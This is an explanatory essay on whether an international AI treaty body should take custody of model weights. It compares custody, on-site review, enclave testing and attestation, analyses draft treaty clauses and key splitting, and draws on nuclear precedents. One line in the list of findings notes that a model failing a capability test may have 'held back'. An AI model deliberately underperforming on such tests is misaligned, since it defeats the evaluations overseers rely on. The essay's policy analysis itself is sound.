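# Whether an AI treaty body should ever take custody of model weights

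## Model weights, custody and the alternatives to it

An international agreement to limit advanced AI would need a way to check that its members comply. The familiar approach is to set up a treaty body, an international organisation that the agreement makes responsible for checking, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks civilian nuclear programmes. Such a body could ask an AI developer for chip inventories, electricity records, training logs and interviews with staff. Its most sensitive request would be for a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that, with the code to run them, make up a working AI model. Whoever holds a working copy can run the model, study it, alter it and pass it on. A treaty body with a copy could examine the model very thoroughly, but it would also be one more place from which the model could leak.

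### What weights are

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into numbers and combines them with its own stored numbers, called weights or parameters, through many layers of multiplication and addition. The result is a probability for each possible next token, which is a short word or part of one. The weights start out random. During training, a program gives the model a passage, compares its prediction with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions or refuse certain requests. Along the way, they save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment.

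The code that runs a model is separate from its weights. It sets the order of the calculation, is short by comparison, and much of it is public knowledge. With random weights, it produces noise. Training data are also separate from the weights, which do not store the training text in readable form, although a model can often reproduce passages of it. Chips are the machines that do the arithmetic. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) counts chips, data and algorithms as the crucial inputs to AI, and argues that chips are the easiest to control because they are physical objects. Weights are produced from these inputs and stored as a file.

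Nearly all the expense of building a model goes into that file. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with a trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, takes

6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

Suppose, for illustration, that one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The run would then take about 83 million chip-hours, or about ten weeks on 50,000 chips, and cost roughly $170 million. Many models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which lowers the cost, while failed experiments, data and salaries add to it.

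Copying the result is another matter. At one byte per weight, the same model takes up

10¹² weights × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte,

which fits on a portable drive. A byte is eight bits, so a line that carries 1 gigabit per second moves the file in

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

Developers often store weights at two bytes each, which doubles the transfer time. They can also compress them to half a byte each, which halves the time but loses some quality. A line ten times as fast takes 13 minutes.

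Copying a file of model weights leaves the original intact, so an inspector cannot detect the copying by checking for missing material, as they could by weighing a store of enriched uranium. No one can recall the copy afterwards, since its holder may have made more. The copy loses commercial value as newer models overtake it, but it keeps whatever dangerous skills the model had.

### Possession and access

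Custody means physical possession of a usable copy of the weights, together with control over who may run or copy it. A treaty body that holds the weights on an encrypted drive does not have custody if only the developer has the key, because the body cannot use the copy. An inspector who queries a model on the developer's server has access to the model but not custody, because the inspector has no copy of the weights.

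Black-box access lets someone only send a model inputs and read its outputs, as any chatbot user can. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's internal activity and weights, and often retrain it. An examiner with white-box access can study the model's internal activity as it processes a question about pathogens, or retrain it briefly to see whether a skill it appeared to lack comes back. Ben Harack, who studies international AI governance at Oxford, wrote in April 2026 that developers generally gave outside evaluators only black-box access, and he sees better privacy technology as the way to deepen it (Harack 2026, in *AI Verification*). A body with custody has white-box access at any time, but white-box access does not require custody. Much of the case for custody therefore depends on how much more a body can learn by holding the weights than by visiting to inspect them.

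Another tool that matters to every arrangement is the hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits, or 64 characters when written out. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. A developer can therefore deposit a model's fingerprint with a treaty body on the day training ends. This deposit, called a hash commitment, reveals nothing useful about the weights. An inspector who later asks to examine the model can recompute the fingerprint from the file on offer and compare it with the deposited one.

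A match shows only that this is the file the developer committed to. It gives no information about how the model behaves or about other files. The sensitivity to single bits is also a nuisance in practice, because compressing a model to run it more cheaply, or training it for one more afternoon, changes the hash, and the new hash gives no indication of whether the change was trivial or important.

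### Four arrangements

Under custody, the developer hands over a copy of the weights with the code to run them, and the treaty body keeps both on its own machines. The body can then test the model without asking permission or showing the developer its tests, and can test it again years later when better tests exist. Running the model takes modest equipment. A trillion weights at one byte each need a little over a terabyte of chip memory, which one large server can supply, though retraining takes several times more. If the body has sole custody, the safety of its copy depends entirely on its own security and the honesty of its staff. In shared custody, a stored copy opens only when two or more parties act together, for example because each holds part of the key. That protects against a lone thief or a single corrupt official. But if one of those parties must always be the host state, where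 the developer works, that state can block access when suspicion is highest. Letting any two of three key-holders open the copy removes this veto, but the other two can then open it against the host state's wishes. Splitting the key also protects the copy only in storage. Someone must decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the machine then may be able to copy them.

In an on-site review, inspectors examine the model at the developer's premises, with white-box access if the agreement grants it, and leave with their results but no copy of the weights. The main leak risk is the inspectors themselves. Harack points out that people notice and remember things beyond their task, whereas both sides can check code byte by byte to make sure it passes on only what it should. Because the developer owns the machines, it could also show the inspectors a less dangerous model than the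 one they came to examine. A hash commitment reduces this risk, provided the inspectors can trust the computer that calculates the hash.

A third route sends the tests to the model. In remote enclave testing, the treaty body's test program runs against the weights inside a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the machine's operator, and only the agreed results come out. The enclave can also hide the tests from the developer. As Harack notes, a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a developer who knows the questions beforehand can train the model to pass them. Harack thinks the commercial version of this technology is good enough to start with for ordinary commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. For the most sensitive cases,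 Harack proposes a neutral data center that both sides oversee. This is a trusted cluster, a small computing site that both sides have checked and guard together. Such an arrangement is close to shared custody. The weights enter a building that the rival helps to guard, and they stay out of joint possession only if they are encrypted outside the computation and erased afterwards.

With attestation alone, the treaty body receives hash commitments and signed statements, usually made by hardware, of which program or model ran. In some schemes it also has parts of the training run repeated to check the records. No outsider tests the model. This option exposes the least, but it only shows what ran and for how long, which may or may not be what the treaty is about.

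### Five findings

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, divides the field differently, into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity. It also examines how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that someone can check. A claim such as "the developer complied" is too vague to test, and an arrangement that serves one claim well can be useless for another. A finding is a conclusion about compliance that the treaty body can state and defend with its evidence. A treaty that limits advanced AI could call for five findings.

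1. **The model examined is the one that the developer trained or deployed.** Every test result depends on this. A hash commitment ties the examined file to an earlier deposit, but something else must tie the deposit to the model that customers or soldiers actually use. That model may also run with added instructions, filters and tools that are not in the weights.

2. **Training stayed within a limit.** The limit might be a cap on arithmetic operations, like the 1.2 × 10²⁶ worked out above. The size of the file gives away the number of weights. It does not give the number of training tokens, which is the other half of the product, so even a perfect copy of the finished model leaves the question open. The evidence lies in the chips and the training records.

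3. **The model lacks a forbidden capability or behaviour.** This is where direct examination of a model counts for most. It is also a negative claim. One success at a forbidden task proves that the model has the capability, while a failure may mean only that the examiner asked badly, or that the model held back.

4. **No undeclared copies or models exist.** Here the negative covers a whole country. Harack and colleagues describe the burden of proof for negative claims as asymmetric, and they assume, to be on the safe side, that developers will be able to spread large training runs over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. A treaty body that holds one declared copy learns nothing from it about a second.

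5. **A copy was destroyed.** Inspectors can watch a machine shred a drive. Whether it was the last copy is the fourth finding over again. Custody adds a twist, because once a treaty body has held the weights, the host state will want the same assurance from the treaty body.

Harack and colleagues judge that agreements regulating computations in data centers could not be verified if states implemented them today, but could be after five years of serious effort. That effort would go into purpose-built verification hardware in data centers and a jointly checked data center for private computations. The five-year estimate uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress and treaties that cover secret military uses. It is a forecast of technical feasibility and assumes that governments want these systems built.

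### Where the diplomacy stands

No AI treaty body exists, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are not negotiating one in public. China's Ministry of Commerce said on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended the next day without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*. The two governments did announce a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House text that refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and a Chinese text that refers to AI.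 Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel.

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three expected subjects for the November China-US AI dialogue: a shared grading of AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and a place for more countries in the discussion. Wallstreetcn carried the article as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss"). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would fall well short of letting each side test the other's models.

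Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Trump spoke against global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In an interview afterwards, Bessent reported only one AI result, an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He also called the technological lead of American labs the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government that believes this will be reluctant to place its developers' weights with a body that includes China. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work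 (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Neither government appears to have published a result from the November dialogue by early December, and it is unclear whether officials held a separate session or left the subject to their leaders. On 24 November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China-US AI dialogue should discuss next"), Gilad Abiri was still proposing that the dialogue cover what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff issues still unresolved.

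## What treaty drafts would let an international body hold, and why

Governments are still discussing incident alerts and testing practices, so the detailed designs for an AI treaty body come from researchers, who disagree about whether it should hold model weights. One draft agreement would have states give the body copies of certain models on request. An older proposal would make an international body the only builder and owner of advanced AI. Another design would leave the models where they are and send auditors.

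### The checkpoint clause in the MIRI draft

The closest thing to a custody clause comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. A Coalition Technical Body would verify compliance under an Executive Council. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and either could veto the technical body's decisions.

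The draft regulates training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Runs below 10²² operations need not be reported. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, the state must report the run in advance, open its code and data to supervised review, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations, but the technical body can make exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The ban starts at 10²³ operations for further training of models that existed before the agreement.

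These limits are low. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² operations in about a week. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the ceiling. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example would take 120 times the ceiling.

For runs in the monitored band, two neighbouring clauses differ on whether model weights can leave the training site. Article IV.2(c) bars inspectors from removing storage devices or data from the site. Under Article IV.2(d), however, the state "will provide checkpoints of the model to the CTB [the technical body] upon request", including the finished model. A checkpoint is data, so if the technical body is to store one at its own facilities, the state would have to send out data that inspectors may not remove themselves.

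The clauses are compatible if they concern different people. The inspectors represent the United States and China, while the checkpoints go to the technical body. On this reading, international staff may have a copy even though a rival's officials may not take one. However, under Article X.4(b), the technical body must pass everything it receives or generates to the American and Chinese verification services, and it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. If a checkpoint counts as information under Article X, both services would receive any checkpoint sent to the technical body. That would conflict with Article XIII.2, which gives no party access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. A lawyer would probably let the specific rule about models override the general rule about information, but a government with a valuable model would want that written into the treaty.

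*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same checkpoint duty, but its article on training doesn't ban removing data. Its agency would answer to a council of fifteen states and would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. This protects a developer's secrets better, but it requires rival governments to trust the agency's judgement, and Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to insist on judging for themselves.

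Because of the ceiling, most of the models that states would have to share under the MIRI draft would be modest ones. Scher and colleagues describe models trained with about 10²² operations as innocuous so far. However, the draft's definitions let in some much stronger models. Further training of an old model counts as a training run, and a checkpoint of that model contains the old weights as well as the changes. At six operations per weight per token, further training of the trillion-weight model reaches the reporting threshold after

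10²² ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁹ tokens.

A developer that updated an old frontier model with 1.7 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the 20 trillion in its original training, would have to give the technical body a complete copy of the model on request. The same seems to apply to any large training run that the technical body allows as an exception.

The technical body would use the checkpoints to learn how capable models of a given size have become, and so whether the thresholds need to change. It could order a pause if a half-trained model showed worrying abilities. Scher and colleagues also point out that a new way of prompting can make an old model perform much better, which is a reason to re-examine models that have already passed.

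The draft leaves the details of monitoring to an unwritten annex, which would have to define what it means to "provide" checkpoints. Article XIII lets the technical body's officials run tests either at its own facilities or at monitored chip clusters, which could include the developer's. The body would have custody if it kept copies at its own facilities, but only access if it always tested at the developer's site, since no copy would need to leave. The draft also leaves open how many checkpoints the body may request, who holds the encryption keys and when the body must delete its copies. Oddly, the main text has more detailed protections for training data, which staff may see only under supervision, with access logs and safeguards against duplication. For checkpoints, it offers little beyond a general promise of robust security.

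### Confinement, joint ownership and audits

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which came out a year before the MIRI draft and shares an author with it, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe an approach that gives the checking side no copy of the weights. They ask how one state could oversee every running copy of another state's model, for instance to make sure that nobody uses it to design weapons. The overseer has to know where all the copies are and that each one runs under the agreed controls. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to confine the weights to a few monitored locations, with security strong enough to stop even the developer from taking a copy out. The developer can still use the model there but can no longer copy it freely.

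Confinement divides custody between the developer, who keeps possession of the weights, and the monitors, who gain some control over copying. It directly addresses the problem of undeclared copies, which keeping a copy in a treaty body's vault does not. But it works only from the day it begins, since nobody can show that no copy left earlier. It also requires security that insiders cannot defeat and foreign governments can verify, and Scher and Thiergart think investment in that security has to start early. They mention two variants. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, which would make confinement depend on the security of those chips. More speculatively, one layer of the model could run only in a central, monitored data center, so that copies elsewhere would not work without it. That fails if someone can reproduce the missing layer.

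In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go much further towards central control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match or outperform people at most valuable work. Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to train models using more than a set amount of computing, for which they suggest 10²⁴ operations. Its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else. They think it is too late to check models after training, because a system can improve rapidly during it, so the consortium's overseers could abort a run at the first signs of danger.

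MAGIC would develop the models itself, so it would not need to take custody of them from another developer. No company would have to hand over a copy, and no host state could substitute a weaker model for the real one. States would still have to verify that nobody was training in secret elsewhere, and MAGIC's own models would not help with that. States would also have to trust the consortium's staff, and the country where it is based, with the most powerful models in existence.

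Hausenloy and colleagues propose one of the most secure sites on Earth, cut off from the internet and in a neutral country such as Singapore, with teams that work in separate compartments. *Taking control* (2023) repeats the proposal and adds regular vulnerability testing. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that including more countries may directly weaken security, so they would have many states join the ban but few take part in the most advanced research. That is sensible for security, but a state that gives up its own programme and has no one at the site would have to rely on other people's reports.

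Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a much less intrusive agency. It would set standards, spread the benefits of AI and monitor compliance. Monitoring would begin by comparing what companies publish with what they have promised, then add remote cryptographic checks, and only later include visits to the largest data centers. Even then, inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. National institutes would test the models, and Belfield expects them to need managed access and "perhaps the weights themselves". A company may well prefer to show its weights to its own government. Other states would then have to trust that government's results, unless the international agency could repeat the tests.

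### What possession adds to access

The first argument usually given for custody is that it would help settle disputes over test results. If inspectors report that a model can help design a pathogen, and the host state replies that their test was faulty, a treaty body with its own copy of the weights can rerun the test in front of both sides, or run a better one years later. Inspectors without a copy can do this only if the developer has kept the weights and the host state lets them back in.

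A treaty could deal with much of this without moving any weights. It could require developers to keep old checkpoints under seal on their own premises, which is cheap at about a terabyte each, and to deposit a hash of every one. The hash would reveal if a developer later produced a different file. It could not restore a deleted file, but the treaty could make a missing checkpoint itself a violation. The body would then have lost the evidence but would know who was responsible. That is probably enough for most disputes between states that still want the agreement to survive.

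A host state could leave the treaty, as North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the MIRI draft allows withdrawal on twelve months' notice. Inspectors would then have no right to enter, and a seal on the state's premises would protect nothing. The best argument for custody is that a copy of the weights held abroad would survive the withdrawal.

Still, the surviving copy would show only what a declared model could do when the state last handed one over. A government preparing to break out of the agreement would more likely train the worrying model in secret, or find reasons to delay the next delivery. Old test results would also survive a withdrawal, and would be more credible if the host's own experts had signed them at the time, so the stored copy matters mainly for questions nobody thought to ask while the state was a member, such as whether an old model already had a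 skill that later turned up in a weapons programme. The departing state would presumably want its property back. The MIRI draft's withdrawal article covers removing or disabling chips in some detail but does not mention checkpoints that the technical body already has.

Custody also prevents the host from swapping the model between inspections, but a hash deposited on the day of the handover protects against that just as well. Custody doesn't stop a developer from handing over a weakened model in place of the real one. To connect the file to the model in actual use, Scher and Thiergart suggest hashing the weights and code while the model runs in deployment, and comparing the result with the hash from the test. Custody has a small advantage here because the body can calculate its hash for the comparison on a computer it trusts. Inspectors could get most of that advantage by bringing a trusted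 computer with them, if the developer could be sure that the computer never left with the weights.

MAGIC's argument about timing is really a case for being present during training. Someone has to watch the run with the authority to stop it. Inspectors at the site could fill that role, and they would see a dangerous result sooner than colleagues waiting for a checkpoint to arrive.

### What possession costs

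A treaty body that holds copies of model weights gives thieves one more place to attack. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. A treaty body has no government of its own, so it would have to rely on states for that help. The states best able to protect it also have the most to gain from what it holds, and they would supply some of its staff. Because the body would hold models from competing developers, one successful break-in could yield several of them. On-site review avoids this risk because it doesn't gather copies in one place.

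The harm from a leak would depend on the model. Most checkpoints held under the MIRI draft would come from systems far behind the frontier, and developers have already published the weights of many larger models. Leaking one of these checkpoints would embarrass the body and annoy the model's owner. Leaking an updated frontier model could be much more serious, but the draft applies the same checkpoint clause to both.

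Custody could also give the body too much power, because whoever holds a model can use it as well as test it. In the MIRI draft, the body answers to two states. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse parts of their agreement, but argue that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would be in charge of it. That argument supports having an agreement, but it does not show that the technical body needs to store anyone's weights.

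The concern is greater with MAGIC, because the consortium would hold the best models in the world and nobody outside would have anything comparable. *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what happens if one country's project takes the lead. Other countries might force it to share the weights by threatening war or by cutting off parts it needs to make chips. A consortium of governments would be harder to threaten, since it would have more military and economic power and could include the whole chip supply chain. Joint ownership can therefore restrain the strongest member while leaving outsiders with less influence than before. On-site access leaves each model with its developer and the balance of power roughly unchanged.

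States may also refuse to join. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Both objections were to inspection, so a promise to leave the weights in place will not win over every government or company. Custody goes further than inspection and is likely to meet more resistance. Scher and colleagues seem to expect this. In their staged path to an agreement, early confidential exchanges between the United States and China cover the purpose and capabilities of important systems but explicitly exclude the weights.

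Hausenloy and colleagues expect joint ownership to attract countries without leading AI companies to MAGIC, because it would give them influence and a share of the benefits that they could not get alone. The United States and China would give up far more, and without them the ban would not cover the developers that matter most.

### Splitting the key

Shared custody is meant to preserve a copy of the weights after a withdrawal without letting any one party use it. The developer encrypts the weights with a key, a long random number, and gives the encrypted file to the treaty body. Several holders each receive a piece of the key, called a share. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes related, earlier arms-control proposals that would use cryptographic commitments and escrows to reveal treaty declarations in stages.

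In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better way to share a key than cutting it in half. Cutting it would reveal half the digits to each holder, and nobody could open the file if either half were lost. Shamir's method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through any one point.

A small example shows how it works. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so that 12 becomes 1 and 22 becomes 0. For a negative number, add 11 until it is no longer negative, so −4 becomes 7. Let the secret key be 7. The person who deals out the shares picks a random number, here 5, and forms the line

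f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 11).

The secret is the value at x = 0, which nobody receives. The three holders get the next three values:

- the treaty body gets f(1) = 12, which becomes **1**;
- the host state gets f(2) = 17, which becomes **6**;
- a third state gets f(3) = 22, which becomes **0**.

Any two of them can work out the slope of the line and follow it back to x = 0.

- Treaty body and host state: the slope is (6 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 5, and f(0) = 1 − 5 = −4, which becomes 7.
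- Host state and third state: the slope is (0 − 6) ÷ (3 − 2) = −6, which becomes 5, and f(0) = 6 − 2 × 5 = −4, which becomes 7.
- Treaty body and third state: the slope is (0 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1) = −1 ÷ 2. Since −1 becomes 10, this is 10 ÷ 2 = 5, and f(0) = 1 − 5 = −4, which becomes 7.

One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The treaty body knows that the line has the value 1 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 1, and if it were 2, the slope would be 10. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and because the dealer chose the slope at random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely. Real systems use a prime number with dozens of digits instead of 11, and a curve instead of a line when more than two holders must agree.

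If the host state withdraws, the other two holders can still read the evidence. The host state will realize this before it signs, so it will care a great deal about who the third state is.

The dealer could also cheat by handing out shares that do not fit together, which the holders might discover only when they tried to open the file in a crisis. *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (2025) describes a remedy in which the dealer publishes a proof along with the shares, so that the holders can check both the dealer's work and the shares that others received. The proof ensures that the shares produce a key, but not that the key opens the right model, so the holders would still need to decrypt the file at least once and compare its hash with the developer's earlier deposit.

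Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes splitting the weights for a different purpose: to stop the United States from taking over the project once AGI exists. Under this proposal, which Forethought presents as work in progress, nine founding governments led by the United States would build AGI together. They would encrypt the weights and distribute the parts among themselves, and only a two-thirds majority of the founders could decrypt them, "if technically feasible". Six of the nine would have to agree, so any four could block decryption. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes on ordinary business but could not decrypt the weights alone. Forethought lists weaker security among the possible drawbacks of an international project, because more actors would be involved.

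All these schemes have the limit already described, which is that a split key protects the weights only until someone decrypts them to run the model. If the holders rebuilt the key to decrypt the file, anyone who obtains it can decrypt every other copy of the encrypted file. The holders can switch to a new key afterwards, but that doesn't protect copies made before the switch. Several holders can also decrypt a file together without assembling the key in one place, but the output is still a readable set of weights.

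This is a serious problem for Forethought's project, which would presumably run its models all day in its data centers, half of them in the United States. Forethought would also give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches that shut the data centers down, but these could not recover a copy that had already been taken out. A treaty body that decrypted its copies less often could do so inside a trusted cluster. Splitting the key is most useful for a copy that stays encrypted for years and is needed only in a dispute or after a withdrawal. It would do much less for the routine monitoring in the MIRI draft, where the technical body might decrypt one checkpoint after another while training continues.

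## What nuclear, chemical and biological treaty bodies have held

No treaty body has yet held an AI model, so the practical evidence on custody has to come from dangerous materials. Since 1946, governments have argued over placing uranium, plutonium, nerve agents and the smallpox virus in international custody. They have seldom done it, and only in unusual circumstances.

### International ownership of the atom

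In early 1946, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, concluded that inspectors alone could not keep other countries' nuclear programmes peaceful. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make fissile material, the uranium or plutonium used in bombs. One reason, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, was that the committee thought a body confined to enforcement would know too little to recognise new threats.

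Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, took a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the authority own the output of all plants making fissile material in dangerous quantities, and that it alone do research on atomic explosives. He argued that sole ownership would make inspection easier, because finding a dangerous plant run by anyone else would be enough to prove a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator.

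Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and the veto would stay. Zaidi and Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would have given up secrets while the United States had given up little and could still walk away. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect ended it.

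Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined. Relations were getting worse anyway, and by the middle of 1946 both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. The episode is therefore little evidence of whether an international owner could have kept the material safe. It is more useful for thinking about the order of steps, because the leading country wanted controls before disarmament and its rival wanted the reverse. An AI agreement that required handing over weights could easily lead to a similar dispute over whose models are handed over first.

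Two of the plan's safeguards would also work less well for AI. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee wanted to spread the authority's plants across many countries so that no single power would end up with all of them if the system collapsed. Baruch estimated that a state would need about twelve months to build a bomb after seizing a plant, or less if it had prepared in secret. That delay would have given other countries time to react, whereas anyone who seizes one server holding decrypted weights has a working model the same day.

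The other safeguard, sole ownership, exposes cheating only if the forbidden activity looks different from the permitted one. A uranium enrichment plant is fairly distinctive, but from outside, a data center training a banned model looks much like one answering customer-service questions. The MAGIC consortium would have the same problem.

### A power that the IAEA never used

A weaker form of international custody survived in the Statute of the IAEA, which took effect in 1957. Reactors produce plutonium in their fuel, and a reprocessing plant can chemically separate it for use in new fuel or weapons. To prevent stockpiling, Article XII.A.5 lets the agency "require deposit" of any separated plutonium beyond what a state needs for research and its reactors.

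The Statute requires the agency to protect the material it holds from bad weather, theft, sabotage and armed seizure, and to prevent large amounts from collecting in any one country or region. The agency's guards count as staff and have the same duty of secrecy as its scientists. Its inspectors must check the agency's own handling of material as well as that of its members. An AI treaty body that held model weights would benefit from copying this inspection rule.

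The power covers only projects that the agency supports and arrangements whose parties have asked it to apply safeguards, the agency's term for its inspections and accounting. The agency must also return a deposit promptly when the owner wants it for a permitted use.

In 1977, IAEA's *International Plutonium Management* described a future in which more and more countries would separate plutonium, and suggested that it "may be timely to consider activating" the article. An expert group worked on a storage scheme from 1978 to 1982. According to *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (Berkhout, 1997), the group had difficulty settling which plutonium counted as excess, where to store it and when to release it. It considered designs ranging from permanent agency control of all separated plutonium to a voluntary register with immediate return on request. The group argued mainly about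 whether the agency could refuse to return plutonium if it doubted that the owner's plans were peaceful.

The group never reached a consensus, and the agency's governing board did not approve further work. No member state has ever tried to activate the deposit provisions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Other Fissile Material* (2018). The center also found that Euratom, the European nuclear community, has on paper owned its members' fissile material since the 1950s but has never exercised its right to take control of any. An expert group that reported to the IAEA (2005) blamed the failure of this and similar schemes mainly on disagreement over what states would have to promise to take part. The nuclear industry also grew more slowly than expected, so the problem seemed less urgent.

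Plutonium stocks kept growing. The James Martin Center's figures for the end of 2016 add up to about 333 tonnes of civilian and surplus military plutonium, enough for more than 41,000 bombs at the IAEA's rough figure of 8 kilograms each. Nine governments have agreed to guidelines under which they publish their holdings every year, but nobody checks whether they comply.

The same figures show that states will sometimes leave dangerous material abroad. Japan had 9.9 tonnes of separated plutonium at home and 37.1 tonnes in other countries, mostly because its power companies had paid for spent fuel to be reprocessed in Britain and France, and the plutonium stayed there. Berkhout notes that successful multinational arrangements in this field generally grew out of trade. A treaty body that only wants to inspect a model has no comparable service to offer its developer.

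The failed plutonium talks are still not a strong argument against custody of weights. Governments feared losing the use of their plutonium, because a deposit left them with less of it and the agency might not give it back. A developer that deposits a copy of its weights can keep using the original. The dispute over release would return only if the treaty also confined the developer's own copies to monitored sites, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. A developer that deposits a copy does lose exclusive possession of its weights, a problem the plutonium negotiators never faced because storing plutonium does not duplicate it.

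### Fuel in Kazakhstan and dust on cotton cloth

The IAEA owns one large stock of nuclear material, a bank of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium delivered in 2019 to a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. Donors, including the United States, the European Union and the investor Warren Buffett, gave about $150 million for the bank. A country can apply to buy from it if a political dispute cuts off its normal supply of reactor fuel.

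The bank shows that an international agency can own strategic material on a member's territory while the host provides the guards. But it is an easy case. The agency bought the uranium on the open market, so no government had to surrender anything. The uranium is enriched to less than 5 per cent, whereas bombs need around 90 per cent, and the agency could buy more if someone stole it. The agency also does not use the bank to judge compliance, because the bank's purpose is to reassure buyers.

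The agency relies on much smaller quantities for its findings. Inspectors wipe surfaces inside a nuclear plant with squares of cotton cloth, seal the cloths in bags and send them to the agency's laboratory near Vienna and to partner laboratories in member states. The IAEA expert group noted that chemists could routinely measure concentrations below one part in a million million, which it likened to a lump of sugar dissolved in the Baltic Sea.

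North Korea found out in 1992 how much such traces can reveal. It had told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, in 1990. Separated plutonium carries a kind of clock. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, turns into americium with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing strips the americium out, after which it starts to build up again. After t years, the share of plutonium-241 that has turned into americium is

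1 − 2^(−t/14.3),

or about 5 per cent after one year and 14 per cent after three. The samples contained plutonium of several different ages, so North Korea must have separated it more than once. The agency asked to visit two sites that it suspected of holding the waste. North Korea refused and, in March 1993, announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A few specks of dust supported a finding of undeclared production, which is among the hardest findings to reach, and the agency never had to hold North Korea's plutonium. The specks could not show how much plutonium there was, and that question stayed open for years.

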